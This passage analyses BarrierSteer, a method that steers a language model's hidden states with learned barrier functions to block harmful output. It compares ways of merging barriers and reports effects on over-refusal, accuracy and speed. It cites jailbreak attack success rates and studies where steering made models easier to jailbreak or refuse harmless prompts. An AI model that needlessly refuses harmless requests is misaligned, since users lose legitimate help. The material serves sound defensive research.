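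Enforcing only the worst two barriers can also make the correction jump. If the second- and third-lowest barriers have nearly equal values, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap their order and produce a very different correction. Ames and colleagues design their controllers to avoid such jumps, which can make a machine switch rapidly back and forth. Jumps are less of a concern in a language model, whose hidden state already changes abruptly from token to token.

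BarrierSteer makes at most one correction per token, and applying Top-2 a second time to the same hidden state would not necessarily satisfy every barrier. In the example, the first application leaves the barriers at 0, 0 and −0.3, so the second selects barrier 3 and one of the two tied at zero. If it selects barrier 1, the movement is (0, 0, 0.5) and all three conditions hold. If it selects barrier 2, the movement is (−0.24, 0, 0.18), which repairs barrier 3 but lowers barrier 1 to −0.24 (own calculation).

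When α is small, the full program can restrict movements that are still safe. Suppose a fraud barrier triggers a correction while a violence barrier stands at 0.5, having just fallen by 0.3. At α = 0.01, a value Tran and colleagues tested, the violence condition allows a fall of only 0.005. The program therefore cancels nearly all of the latest fall, even though the state is well inside the safe set for violence. At α = 1, which they used for the fourteen barriers, the condition allows a fall of 0.5, so no correction for violence is needed.

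### When barriers conflict

The full program always has a solution if the gradients are linearly independent (no gradient is a weighted sum of the others) and the movement can be any length. The system can then raise each barrier by any amount while holding the rest fixed. Fourteen gradients in a space of 1,536 dimensions will almost certainly be independent.

Even when the gradients are independent, the correction can be unreasonably large. If two barriers have the same shortfall s and gradients of length 1 separated by an angle θ, their weights are equal by symmetry, and the shortest correction has length s / cos(θ/2). The table compares this length with that of the correction for one barrier alone (own calculation).

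| Angle between gradients | Length of correction, relative to one barrier |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 |
| 90° | 1.4 |
| 120° | 2.0 |
| 170° | 11.5 |
| 179° | 115 |

When the two gradients are 170° apart, their pushes nearly cancel, so the system must move the state a long way sideways to raise both barriers. At exactly 180°, no movement raises both. More generally, the program has no solution when some non-negative weights make the weighted sum of the gradients zero and the same weights make the weighted sum of the shortfalls positive.

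A very large correction is probably worse than none. The gradients describe the barriers only near the current state, so the predicted barrier values may be wrong after a large correction. The later layers also receive a vector unlike those they normally process, which may produce garbled text.

Tran and colleagues' results suggest that severe conflicts are uncommon among their barriers. Most of the fourteen barriers, used alone, reduced the harmful rate across all categories from 22.8% without steering to between 3% and 6%. This would be hard to explain if their gradients usually opposed one another. Measuring the angles between the gradients would be a more direct test. Conflicts seem more likely if a developer adds a barrier with a different purpose, such as preventing needless refusals.

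In robotics, barriers can also conflict because a machine can only move so fast. Ames and colleagues define a barrier for a system whose inputs must stay within fixed limits, such as a car's maximum braking force. A function counts as a valid barrier only if, at every state in the region where it applies, some permitted input meets its condition. This requirement applies to each barrier separately, so valid barriers can still be incompatible. If no movement in the three-barrier example may be longer than 1.3, the system can satisfy any one or two of the barriers but not all three, which require a movement of 1.37 (own calculation).

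BarrierSteer avoids this kind of incompatibility because it sets no limit on the length of corrections. A developer who did set one would need a rule for which conditions to relax. Ames and colleagues use such a rule for a different conflict, between safety and performance. Their cruise control is meant to reach a chosen speed while keeping a safe distance from the car in front, and these goals conflict if that car is slower. The program allows the speed to miss its target by an amount δ, with a penalty, but the safe distance is a strict requirement.

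The same device could soften the barriers themselves. Each condition may then fall short by δₖ, with a penalty of (p/2)δₖ², where p sets how heavily a shortfall is penalized. This only adds 1/p to each diagonal entry Gₖₖ in the problem for the weights. The program then always has a solution, even if two gradients are exact opposites. But δₖ is measured in the barrier's own units, so a barrier with larger scores gets priority, and calibration becomes necessary again.

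### SaP's penalties

SaP, the method that Tran and colleagues compare most closely with their own, enforces its constraints less exactly. Chen and colleagues pass the hidden state through a linear layer that sets negative outputs to zero, producing 16,384 features, and define each facet as a linear condition on these features. These constraints are more flexible than flat boundaries in the hidden state, but less flexible than BarrierSteer's five-layer networks.

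SaP trains its facets with a hinge loss much like the one in BarrierSteer's joint training. The main difference is how SaP chooses the facet that an unsafe example must violate. It starts with the most violated facet, as BarrierSteer does with its barriers. But if most of the examples go to only a few facets, it randomly tries moving some to other facets that they also violate, and keeps the moves that spread the examples more evenly. Chen and colleagues still found that many facets stayed largely inactive during training.

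During generation, SaP looks for the nearest hidden state that satisfies every facet. It measures distance by adding up the absolute changes to all the entries, which favours large changes to a few entries. BarrierSteer's squared distance spreads the change across the entries in proportion to the gradient. SaP approximates the solution with 100 steps of gradient descent on a sum of three terms:

- the distance from the original hidden state;
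- a penalty for each violated facet, proportional to the violation;
- a reward for each satisfied facet, proportional to how far inside it the state lies.

A penalty does not guarantee that a condition will hold. If its weight is too small, the penalty for leaving a facet violated is lower than the penalty for moving the state. The state may move further than necessary if the weight is too large. The weights also differ greatly between models. Chen and colleagues gave violations a weight of 0.25 on Ministral-8B and 10 on Qwen2-1.5B. They gave the reward for satisfied facets a weight of zero on Ministral-8B and 5,000 on Qwen2-1.5B.

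SaP has one advantage over BarrierSteer: it recalculates the gradient after each small step, so it can follow a curved boundary, whereas BarrierSteer makes a single correction using the gradient at the starting point. Adding new constraints is harder in SaP, perhaps because of how it learns them rather than how it enforces them. The sum of penalties can take an extra term, but the facets share one set of features and learn together, so Tran and colleagues expect that a new facet may require retraining.

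Tran and colleagues also tested whether stronger penalties would make SaP more effective. When they varied the weight on violations from 1 to 20 on Gemma-2-9B, the attack success rate stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%. This suggests that the remaining failures come more from where the learned boundaries lie, or how the optimisation uses them, than from a weak penalty.

Chen and colleagues found that an accurate classifier does not necessarily supply good corrections. They replaced SaP's facets with an ordinary neural network of the same size, trained to classify states as safe or unsafe, and kept the steering procedure. On Llama-2-7B, the network classified 97.3% of test examples correctly, compared with 91.2% for the facets. But an attack that optimises the wording of prompts succeeded 30% of the time with no defence, 27.1% with the network and 0.4% with the facets. Evidently the network could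 separate safe states from unsafe ones even though its gradient did not point towards states that produce safe text.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to SaP's geometric structure. BarrierSteer's results weaken that explanation, because its barriers are also ordinary neural networks and they steer well. BarrierSteer differs from the failed network in its loss function and correction rule, and either could account for the improvement.

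## How does log-sum-exp merge the barriers into one?

Log-sum-exp (LSE) replaces all the barriers with a single function of the hidden state. The system can then use the one-barrier correction however many classifiers it carries. Tran and colleagues make this the default version of BarrierSteer. For K barriers, the merged barrier is:

B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + … + e^(−κb_K))

Log-sum-exp computes an exponential for each barrier, adds the exponentials, and takes the logarithm of the sum. A lower barrier value produces a larger exponential, so the lowest barriers contribute most to the sum. The developer chooses a positive smoothing parameter, κ (kappa), that controls how much more they contribute.

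### From the minimum to a smooth minimum

A hidden state is in the overlap of the safe sets exactly when its lowest barrier value is zero or above, so the plain minimum, min(b₁, …, b_K), merges the barriers without error. Control theorists started with this minimum. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Multi-objective Compositions for Collision-Free Connectivity Maintenance in Teams of Mobile Robots*, joined barriers with AND and OR so that a team of robots could avoid collisions and stay in contact. Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt (2017), in *Nonsmooth Barrier Functions with Applications to Multi-Robot Systems*, used the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR. *A Control Barrier Function Composition Approach for Multi-Agent Systems in Marine Applications* (2024) explains how these operations, with a change of sign for NOT, can express any logical combination of barriers.

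The minimum has a kink wherever a different barrier becomes the lowest. Its gradient is barrier 1's gradient on one side and barrier 2's on the other. A robot that crosses the kink receives a sudden change of command, which its motors may not be able to follow.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2019) replaced the minimum with the LSE formula in work on robots whose tasks have deadlines. *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the same formula and drops each barrier from the sum once the robot has completed the corresponding task, which makes the merged barrier less cautious. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, extended the method to nested combinations. In one of their simulations, a vehicle must pass three rectangular obstacles. It clears each one by being left of, right of, above or below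 it, so one formula combines twelve barriers. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety*, used the smooth minimum for machines that respond to some commands less directly than to others. Their later *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* derives an explicit controller from it.

Unlike the plain minimum, LSE lets several barriers influence a language model's correction at once. Its smoothness matters less in a language model and does not explain its speed, since the plain minimum also needs only one gradient.

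### Why B never exceeds the lowest barrier

Let m be the lowest of the K barrier values. Every term e^(−κbₖ) is positive and at most e^(−κm), and at least one term equals e^(−κm). The sum therefore lies between one such term and K of them:

e^(−κm) ≤ Σ e^(−κbₖ) ≤ K e^(−κm)

Taking logarithms and dividing by −κ, which reverses the inequalities, gives:

m − ln(K)/κ ≤ B ≤ m

Molnar and Ames prove the bounds this way, and *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the mirror-image proof for a smooth maximum. The upper bound makes the merged barrier conservative. If B is zero or above, so is every individual barrier, but B can be negative even when every individual barrier is positive.

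The gap between m and B, called the offset, depends on how many barriers are close to the lowest. It is largest when all K barriers are equal, which puts B at its lower bound, ln(K)/κ below them, and it is close to zero when one barrier is far below the rest. With four barriers and κ = 100, the values Tran and colleagues used on HarmBench, the offset is at most 0.014. With fourteen barriers and κ = 0.01, their choice for the separately trained barriers, it can reach 264 (own calculation).

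### One gradient, one correction

Differentiating B with respect to barrier k gives:

pₖ = e^(−κbₖ) / Σⱼ e^(−κbⱼ)

These weights are positive and add up to one. Machine-learning researchers call this function the softmax. By the chain rule, the gradient of the merged barrier is the weighted average of the individual gradients:

∇B = p₁∇b₁ + p₂∇b₂ + … + p_K∇b_K

Since B is a single barrier, the correction comes from the earlier one-barrier formula, with B in place of b. This requires no solver, and software can compute ∇B in one backward pass through all the barrier networks, without calculating the separate gradients first.

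*Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) uses the same combination of LSE and closed-form correction to train robot controllers. A neural network proposes an action, and a final layer makes the smallest change that satisfies the merged barrier. Training has to account for how the network's proposals affect the corrected action. If the correction is computed with a quadratic program, the training software has to solve one for every example and then differentiate the solution. Differentiating an explicit formula takes much less computation. BarrierSteer doesn't train through its correction, so it benefits only from the faster calculation during generation.

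The saving has a price, which becomes visible when the merged condition is written in terms of the individual ones (own derivation):

Σ pₖ(∇bₖ · u + αbₖ) ≥ αH/κ

The quadratic program requires each bracket to be at least zero, while LSE requires only that the brackets' weighted average reach a certain margin. A movement can therefore meet the merged condition while violating one barrier if it exceeds the requirement on another by enough. H is the entropy of the weights, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which ranges from zero when one barrier has all the weight to ln(K) when the weights are equal.

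This also means that LSE does not detect conflicts between barriers. Suppose two barriers have exactly opposite gradients of length 1 and values of −1 and −0.5. The quadratic program then has no solution. With κ = 1, α = 1 and no unsteered movement, the LSE formula moves the state 6.0 units along the gradient of the worse barrier, which raises that barrier to 5.0 and lowers the other to −6.5 (own calculation). The formula fails outright only if the weighted gradients cancel completely, because ∇B is then zero and gives no direction to move in. Wang, Wang and colleagues define the correction as zero in that case.

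Molnar and Ames prove that the merged function is a valid barrier for OR combinations if the original conditions are compatible, but for AND combinations they prove only the bounds. In robotics, a developer must check separately that some permitted command always satisfies the merged condition. BarrierSteer places no limit on the movement, so this check can fail only at states where ∇B vanishes.

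### What kappa changes

The ratio of two barriers' weights is e^(−κ(bᵢ − bⱼ)), so it depends only on the difference between their values multiplied by κ. At κ = 100, a barrier that is 0.1 lower than another gets about 22,000 times its weight. At κ = 0.01, a barrier that is 10 lower gets only 1.1 times the weight (own calculation).

For large κ, the worst barrier has nearly all the weight, the offset shrinks to nothing, and B becomes the plain minimum. The correction then repairs the worst barrier and ignores the rest. This differs from Top-2, which enforces two conditions, although Tran and colleagues liken large κ to it. Very large κ can also cause numerical trouble, as Molnar and Ames warn. At κ = 100, a barrier value of −1 requires e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Subtracting the lowest value before taking exponentials, and adding it back afterwards, avoids this:

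B = m − (1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κ(bₖ − m))

For small κ, all the weights approach 1/K, and

B ≈ (average of the barriers) − ln(K)/κ

The lowest barrier no longer has any special influence on the direction of the correction, but the offset grows without limit. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a robot among obstacles, where a small smoothing parameter brings more obstacles into the gradient and makes the robot more cautious. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) shows that with too much caution, the soft minimum can fall so far below the true minimum that it misclassifies the safety of the robot's current position.

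In BarrierSteer, the offset makes the correction larger. Leaving aside the unsteered movement, the correction must raise B by α times the amount by which B is below zero, and the offset may account for most of that amount. With equal weights, the offset adds α ln(K)/κ to the required increase. This is 264 for the fourteen separate barriers (α = 1, κ = 0.01) and at most 0.00014 for the four HarmBench heads on Qwen2-1.5B (α = 0.01, κ = 100) (own calculation). Changing κ therefore changes both how many barriers influence the direction and how large the correction is. Tran and colleagues say they prefer small κ with fourteen barriers because it takes a broader set of categories into account, which is the first effect. They don't discuss the second, and an experiment that varies only κ can't separate the two.

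A rise of 264 may also be impossible. Each barrier network normalises the 256 activations that feed its output, so the output has a maximum value whatever the hidden state. Tran and colleagues don't report the range of their barrier values. B can be zero or above only if the fourteen barriers average at least 264 (own derivation), so if the networks cannot reach that average, the merged safe set is empty. No state could then meet the correction's target, although the correction might still move the state somewhere useful.

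This makes the choice of trigger important. Tran and colleagues' algorithm uses the any-alarm rule, but elsewhere they write that the system corrects a state when that state violates the merged condition. The two rules differ only slightly when κ is large. With κ = 0.01 and fourteen barriers, a system that used the merged condition as its trigger would steer almost every token, including those that every barrier classifies as safe.

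### The three-barrier example under LSE

In the earlier example, barriers 1, 2 and 3 have values −1, −0.8 and 0.5, and the gradients of barriers 1 and 3 largely oppose each other. The unsteered movement is zero and α = 1. The full quadratic program brings all three barriers to exactly zero with a movement of length 1.37. The table shows the results for the LSE correction (own calculation).

| κ | Merged value B | Weights of barriers 1, 2, 3 | Length of correction | Values afterwards |
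|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 0, −0.80, −0.30 |
| 1 | −1.71 | 0.49, 0.40, 0.11 | 3.0 | 1.11, 1.30, −0.98 |
| 0.1 | −11.44 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 28 | 6.6, 23.3, 2.0 |
| 0.01 | −110.30 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 279 | 49, 235, 44 |

At κ = 100 the movement is (1, 0, 0), the same as correcting only the worst barrier. At κ = 1 the result is worse for barrier 3, which started out satisfied and ends at −0.98. Barrier 3 has only 11% of the weight, so the direction of the movement still lowers its value, and the offset makes the movement nearly three times as long. Barriers 1 and 2 overshoot by more than 1 each.

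Barrier 3 begins to rise only when κ falls below about 0.15, because its weight is then large enough to turn the movement towards a direction that increases it. Every barrier then rises along the chosen direction, so a long enough movement satisfies them all. At κ = 0.01 the movement has length 279, which is about 50 times what would suffice in the same direction and about 200 times the length of the quadratic program's solution.

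Molnar and Ames's formula allows an adjustable buffer that a developer can use to cancel the offset. Adding ln(3)/κ back to B changes the length but not the weights, and therefore not the direction (own calculation).

| κ, with ln(3)/κ added back | Length of correction | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | −0.01, −0.80, −0.29 |
| 1 | 1.08 | −0.24, −0.05, −0.03 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | −0.80, 0.13, 0.67 |

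At κ = 0.01 the correction is now a sensible length, but barrier 1, the worst of the three, has risen only from −1 to −0.80. Averaging spreads a small push over all three barriers, and most of it goes to the two that need it less. Without the offset, which satisfied barrier 1 in the first table, averaging leaves most of the worst violation in place. The averaged direction did help in that table, since a push of the same force along barrier 1's gradient alone would have driven barrier 3 down to about −88.

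Adding the full offset back also means that B can be above the lowest barrier. At small κ, B is then roughly the average of the barriers, so the others can outweigh a single violated one, as they can under an averaging alarm rule. When that happens, the formula makes no correction unless the latest movement was lowering the average fast enough.

A smaller buffer may be a better compromise. In one simulation, Molnar and Ames use ln(2)/κ in place of ln(4)/κ for an obstacle with four sides, because only two sides meet at any corner. A developer with fourteen barriers could measure how many usually have values close to the lowest and base the buffer on that number.

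The system could also merge only some of the barriers. Tran and colleagues' closed form handles two conditions, and they note that these may themselves be merged barriers, though their LSE version merges all the barriers into one. In the example, suppose the system merges barriers 1 and 2 with κ = 1 and enforces barrier 3 separately. The movement then has length 2.5 and leaves the barriers at 0.28, 1.19 and 0 (own calculation). All three conditions hold, whereas merging all three barriers at κ = 1 left barrier 3 at −0.98. The developer would have to know which barriers conflict, but could find out by measuring the angles between their gradients on stored hidden states.

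### Why the scale of each barrier matters

Separately trained barriers have no common scale, but this does not affect the full quadratic program. If the safety threshold is zero, as in BarrierSteer, multiplying a barrier by a positive constant leaves its condition unchanged. With any other threshold, the developer would have to rescale the threshold too.

LSE has no such protection. In the example, multiplying barrier 1 by ten changes its value to −10 and its gradient to (10, 0, 0), but the same hidden states still count as safe. With κ = 0.01, barrier 1's weight rises only from 0.34 to 0.36, but its gradient is ten times longer and now dominates the average. The correction has length 34 and runs almost entirely along the first axis, which drives barrier 3 down to −25 (own calculation). Before the rescaling, the same rule and κ satisfied all three barriers.

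At large κ, scale affects which barrier counts as the worst. Doubling barrier 2 changes its value from −0.8 to −1.6, below barrier 1's −1. At κ = 100, the system then repairs barrier 2 and leaves barrier 1 unchanged. Under Top-2, scale can change the choice among violated barriers only if three or more are violated.

Even when the barriers share a scale, the effect of κ depends on that scale. Multiplying every barrier by c changes the weights in the same way as multiplying κ by c. A κ of 0.01 for one set of barriers may therefore be equivalent to a κ of 1 for a set with values a hundred times smaller. Developers cannot simply copy a published κ to their own classifiers, and must choose it again if they retrain a barrier and its typical values change.

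Molnar and Ames recognise the problem, since barriers in robotics may measure distances, speeds or angles. They suggest passing each barrier through an increasing function that keeps zero at zero, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps all values to between −1 and 1. The safe set stays the same, but the function flattens out for large violations, so the gradient becomes very short. For a single barrier at −3 with a gradient of length 1 and α = 1, tanh increases the length of the correction from 3 to 101 (own calculation). This matters little for a robot that starts inside its safe set and rarely leaves it. But BarrierSteer intervenes only after a barrier has become negative, so multiplying each barrier by a constant is safer.

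A developer can estimate such factors from held-out data, meaning labelled responses not used in training. One method is to run each barrier on safe and unsafe responses from its own category, find the median value for each group, and divide the barrier by the difference between the medians. A value of −0.5 then means roughly the same degree of violation for fraud as for privacy. Training data would work less well because the loss has already pushed those examples towards the correct side of the boundary. The held-out set should also include ordinary harmless requests, which make up little of the training data for BarrierSteer's barriers.

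With more labelled data, the developer could fit an ordinary logistic regression to the held-out scores to convert each score into the log-odds that the response is safe in that category. The regression may also move the point at which a barrier reaches zero, and thus correct a barrier that fires too readily. On this scale, e^(−bₖ) is the odds of harm in category k, so with κ = 1, B is minus the logarithm of the summed odds. If each of fourteen classifiers gives a 1% probability of harm, B is +1.96. If each gives 10%, B falls below zero, to −0.44, although each probability is still low (own calculation). For rare harms, the summed odds are close to the summed probabilities, which are an upper bound on the chance of any harm.

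BarrierSteer could adopt a calibration step, as CAM-Steer does, without retraining its barriers. But two barriers with well-matched values can still have gradients of very different lengths, and at small κ the longer gradient has more influence on the direction of the average. Dividing each barrier by the typical length of its gradient on held-out states would correct for that, but it could make the values less comparable again. A constant factor can match either the values or the gradients. Matching the gradients matters more at small κ, and matching the values matters more at large κ, where they decide which barrier the system corrects.

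## What does combining barriers cost in refusals, accuracy and speed?

The published figures on refusals and accuracy come from BarrierSteer's HarmBench set-up, which trains four barriers together on one dataset. For the fourteen separately trained barriers, Tran and colleagues report only the harmful rate. The figures therefore only suggest how combining those fourteen would affect refusals and accuracy. The effects may well be worse, because more barriers have more chances to fire on harmless text.

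Three benchmarks measure the side effects. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Over-refusal is the share of these prompts that the model refuses. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. GSM8K has school-level word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.

### Steering strength on Qwen2-1.5B

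The table shows how the steering strength α affects Qwen2-1.5B under the LSE merge (κ = 100) and under Top-2. All results are percentages.

| α | Over-refusal, LSE | Over-refusal, Top-2 | MMLU, LSE | MMLU, Top-2 | GSM8K, LSE | GSM8K, Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.44 | 30.32 | 55.65 | 55.69 | 12.95 | 12.43 |
| 0.1 | 60.13 | 49.60 | 50.24 | 55.24 | 12.36 | 11.65 |
| 0.3 | 69.73 | 70.24 | 43.59 | 54.61 | 10.69 | 9.73 |
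| 1.0 | 76.93 | 74.32 | 37.80 | 54.27 | 7.25 | 7.99 |

Under LSE, the model refuses about 74 of the 250 harmless prompts at α = 0.01 and about 192 at α = 1. Its MMLU score loses 58% of its margin over guessing (own calculation). Most of the increase in over-refusal comes between α = 0.01 and 0.1, so a developer who raises α a little for extra safety may already see most of that increase.

Top-2 causes about as much over-refusal as LSE at α = 1 but barely affects MMLU scores. MMLU therefore can't replace a test of over-refusal, since a model can keep nearly all its knowledge and still refuse three in four harmless requests.

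LSE lowers MMLU accuracy much more than Top-2 does, which is hard to explain. At κ = 100, LSE follows the worst barrier almost exactly, unless several barriers are nearly tied for lowest. From the same hidden state, its correction should therefore be no larger than Top-2's, which must also satisfy a second barrier. An earlier version of the paper already contained the same Top-2 accuracy figures, so the two sets of results may come from different runs or different code. It is therefore too early to conclude that Top-2 reduces accuracy less than LSE.

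Over-refusal also varies a lot between runs. At α = 0.1, its standard deviation is 22 percentage points under LSE and 23 under Top-2. A developer who retrains the barriers would have to measure over-refusal again, even at the same α.

### Other models

Tran and colleagues ran the same LSE series on three larger models, again with κ = 100.

| Model | Over-refusal at α = 0.1 | at 0.2 | at 1.0 | GSM8K at α = 0.1 | at 0.2 | at 1.0 |
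|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.00 | 33.80 | 34.20 | 73.65 | 73.50 | 67.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.36 | 44.80 | 49.07 | 20.94 | 18.04 | 16.45 |
| Ministral-8B | 20.96 | 68.27 | 57.87 | 62.55 | 10.29 | 5.79 |

On Gemma, over-refusal stays between 32% and 35% for every α from 0.001 to 1. The MMLU score stays at about 71% or 72% up to α = 0.3, then falls to 65.28% at α = 1. On Ministral, by contrast, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 more than triples over-refusal and cuts the GSM8K score by five-sixths, although results at 0.2 vary widely between runs.

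Neither model size nor the balance of the training data explains which models are sensitive. The two sensitive models, Qwen and Ministral, have 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Unsafe states make up 15% of Qwen's training data and 54% of Ministral's, compared with 24% for Gemma and 4% for Llama (own calculation from the published counts). Gemma's barriers may seldom fire on harmless prompts, in which case α would hardly matter there. Counting how often the barriers fire on XSTest would test this.

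BarrierSteer also lowers Gemma's scores only slightly on a wider set of tests. The model's score for following precise instructions (IFEval) drops from 65.80% to 64.85%, and its score on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) from 38.38% to 38.18%. Its conversation quality, rated out of ten by a judge model, drops from 7.19 to 7.15. Removing a fixed direction from the hidden state instead lowers the IFEval score to 33.09% and the conversation rating to 4.96. Gemma is the model that tolerates BarrierSteer best, so other models may lose more.

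### The smoothing parameter

Tran and colleagues varied κ for the four HarmBench barriers on Gemma, with α = 0.2. They also varied it for the fourteen separate barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, but for those they reported only the harmful rate. The table gives the Gemma results.

| κ | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.80 | 44.28 | 54.69 |
| 10 | 37.87 | 68.80 | 70.00 |
| 25 | 40.00 | 70.45 | 68.16 |
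| 50 | 41.20 | 70.43 | 67.90 |
| 100 | 38.53 | 71.04 | 67.42 |

Gemma scores 71.86% on MMLU without steering. Steering lowers the score by more than 27 points at κ = 1, but by less than one point at κ = 100. Over-refusal differs by only a few points, well within the variation between runs. Tran and colleagues attribute the loss at small κ to excessive smoothing, which can distort hidden states unnecessarily. The merged barrier's offset probably also contributes. With four equal barriers and α = 0.2, it adds 0.28 to the required rise in barrier value at κ = 1, but only 0.003 at κ = 100 (own calculation).

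This matters for the fourteen separate barriers, which Tran and colleagues merged with κ = 0.01 and α = 1. At those settings the offset can add 264, about 950 times as much as at κ = 1 in the Gemma series (own calculation). The comparison is rough because the two sets of barriers may have different scales. Still, in the only κ series with accuracy figures, accuracy was severely damaged at the lowest κ, and the fourteen-barrier test used a κ a hundred times lower. Tran and colleagues report a very low harmful rate for the fourteen merged barriers, but a judge that checks only for harm would also pass needless refusals and garbled text. Running XSTest and MMLU with the same fourteen barriers would show how much of the low rate comes from such responses.

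### Inconsistencies in the published figures

The paper's text gives α = 0.01 as the setting for its main results table, but only the Qwen row matches that value in the α series. The Gemma, Ministral and Llama rows match α = 0.1, so anyone who uses 0.01 on those models will get a weaker defence than the table shows. On Gemma and Llama, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 has little effect on over-refusal, accuracy or the success rate of HarmBench's standard attacks, but it lowers the success rate of attacks optimised against the steered model from 73% to 53% on Gemma and from 18.67% to 1.60% on Llama. On Ministral, it lowers the standard attacks' success rate from 8.57% to 0.83% but raises over-refusal from 15.47% to 20.96%.

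Another problem is that Qwen's GSM8K score falls from 24.94% without steering to about 13% with BarrierSteer, even at α = 0.001. That setting still cancels movements away from safety, so it is not quite equivalent to no steering, but the MMLU score doesn't change at all. Other methods give similar GSM8K scores: 12.43% for adding a fixed direction, 13.12% for removing one, and 12.63% for SaP.

Four such different interventions would be unlikely to damage arithmetic equally, so a fault in the shared test code seems a better explanation, perhaps in how it generates text with Qwen when any steering is attached. Such a fault might not affect MMLU scores, because evaluators normally compare the probabilities of the answer options instead of having the model generate a solution. Running GSM8K with the steering code attached but every correction set to zero would test this. Until someone runs that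 test, 13% is a fairer baseline than 24.94% for judging how α affects Qwen's arithmetic.

Gemma's results have a smaller mismatch. At α = 0.2 and κ = 100, its GSM8K score is 67.42% in the κ series but 73.50% in the α series. The κ-series score has a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so different runs could explain the gap. The GSM8K differences between κ = 10 and κ = 100 are too small to interpret.

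### Side effects in other steering methods

Safety steering can make a model refuse harmless prompts. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, attribute this over-refusal to adding the same refusal vector to every hidden state, whether or not the prompt is harmful. They instead add Δh to each hidden state h, where Δ is a learned matrix. They collect hidden states from harmless prompts and find the directions along which these states have almost no component. Δ responds only to those directions, so Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and their hidden states barely change. Within that restriction, they fit Δ so that it maps the hidden states of harmful prompts to the refusal vector.

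*FineSteer* (2026) compares this kind of selective steering with always-on steering. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 92.8% of the XSTest prompts and solved 87% of the GSM8K problems. With BiPO, an always-on method, these figures fell to 8.4% and 16%. With AlphaSteer, they were 88.0% and 91%, although compliance fell to 60.0% in a second configuration. With FineSteer, which also steers selectively, they were 89.9% and 92%.

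BarrierSteer is selective too, since it acts only when a barrier is negative, yet it can still make Qwen refuse three-quarters of XSTest. This selectivity protects harmless requests only if the barriers can identify them, and the barriers' "safe" training examples were acceptable answers to harmful prompts. AlphaSteer, by contrast, fits its correction directly to harmless prompts. Adding such prompts to the barriers' training data would be an obvious first remedy and would not require a different merge rule.

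The trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts seems to hold for many steering directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) tested directions that correspond to different reasons for refusing. Refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts rose with steering strength for every direction. Directions related to safety and content policy took effect at low strengths, while those related to a model's limited abilities or to unclear requests needed higher strengths. If barriers for different harms vary in the same way, a single α for all fourteen will be too strong for some and too weak for others. The quadratic program could give each barrier its own α, whereas LSE applies one α to the merged barrier.

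A correction can also cause refusals for reasons unrelated to its topic. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured how closely various steering vectors align with the direction in the hidden state that makes a model refuse. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights happened to align with that direction and sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts. Developers could measure barrier gradients the same way before deployment to find the barriers most likely to cause over-refusal.

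The loss of accuracy also varies by model. *Chain of Risk* (2026) steers reasoning models according to several safety principles at once. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B produced about 41% fewer unsafe outputs and lost an average of 1.8 points of accuracy across three benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero also became much safer but lost more accuracy, especially on MMLU and GSM8K.

Standard benchmarks can miss side effects. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examined steering meant to make models refuse fewer harmless requests. The models mostly kept their general ability and their refusals of plainly harmful requests, but they became easier to jailbreak. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found a similar effect from vectors for traits such as self-awareness, which raised the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 24.5% to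 35.0%. Adding a correction that encourages compliance to offset over-refusal could therefore make a model easier to jailbreak.

To address this, Li and Kasneci remove one learned direction from the steering vector. They choose the direction to restore refusals of harmful prompts, subject to limits on false refusals and on how far the vector's intended effect may change. During training, the weight on each limit rises while the vector exceeds that limit and falls once it is back within it, so the weights don't have to be set by hand. A developer could tune α similarly, by setting a maximum acceptable over-refusal rate on held-out harmless prompts and then using the largest α that keeps the rate below that maximum.

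### Speed

Tran and colleagues measured how much time steering adds per token on one Nvidia H200 GPU, processing one response at a time. They used hidden states from unsafe responses, so the times are for tokens that need correction. The table shows the times in milliseconds as the number of barriers grows.

| Barriers | LSE | Top-2 | Quadratic program | Program's time spent on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
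| 4 | 1.27 | 6.78 | 25.09 | 2.42 |
| 12 | 2.42 | 16.35 | 35.13 | 12.28 |
| 28 | 4.66 | 10.07 | 75.19 | 55.31 |
| 44 | 6.81 | 30.09 | 164.13 | 132.04 |
| 60 | 8.84 | 29.19 | 274.77 | 241.60 |

LSE is the fastest throughout, and its time rises about sevenfold as the number of barriers rises fifteenfold, from four to sixty. The quadratic program takes 20 times as long as LSE with four barriers and 31 times as long with sixty (own calculation).

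Solving the program accounts for little of that growth, since the step that includes the solver takes between 18 and 30 ms however many barriers there are. At sixty barriers, computing gradients takes 242 of the 275 ms. Gradient time rises 100-fold as the number of barriers rises 15-fold, even though the barriers are separate networks and each gradient should take the same time regardless of how many others exist.

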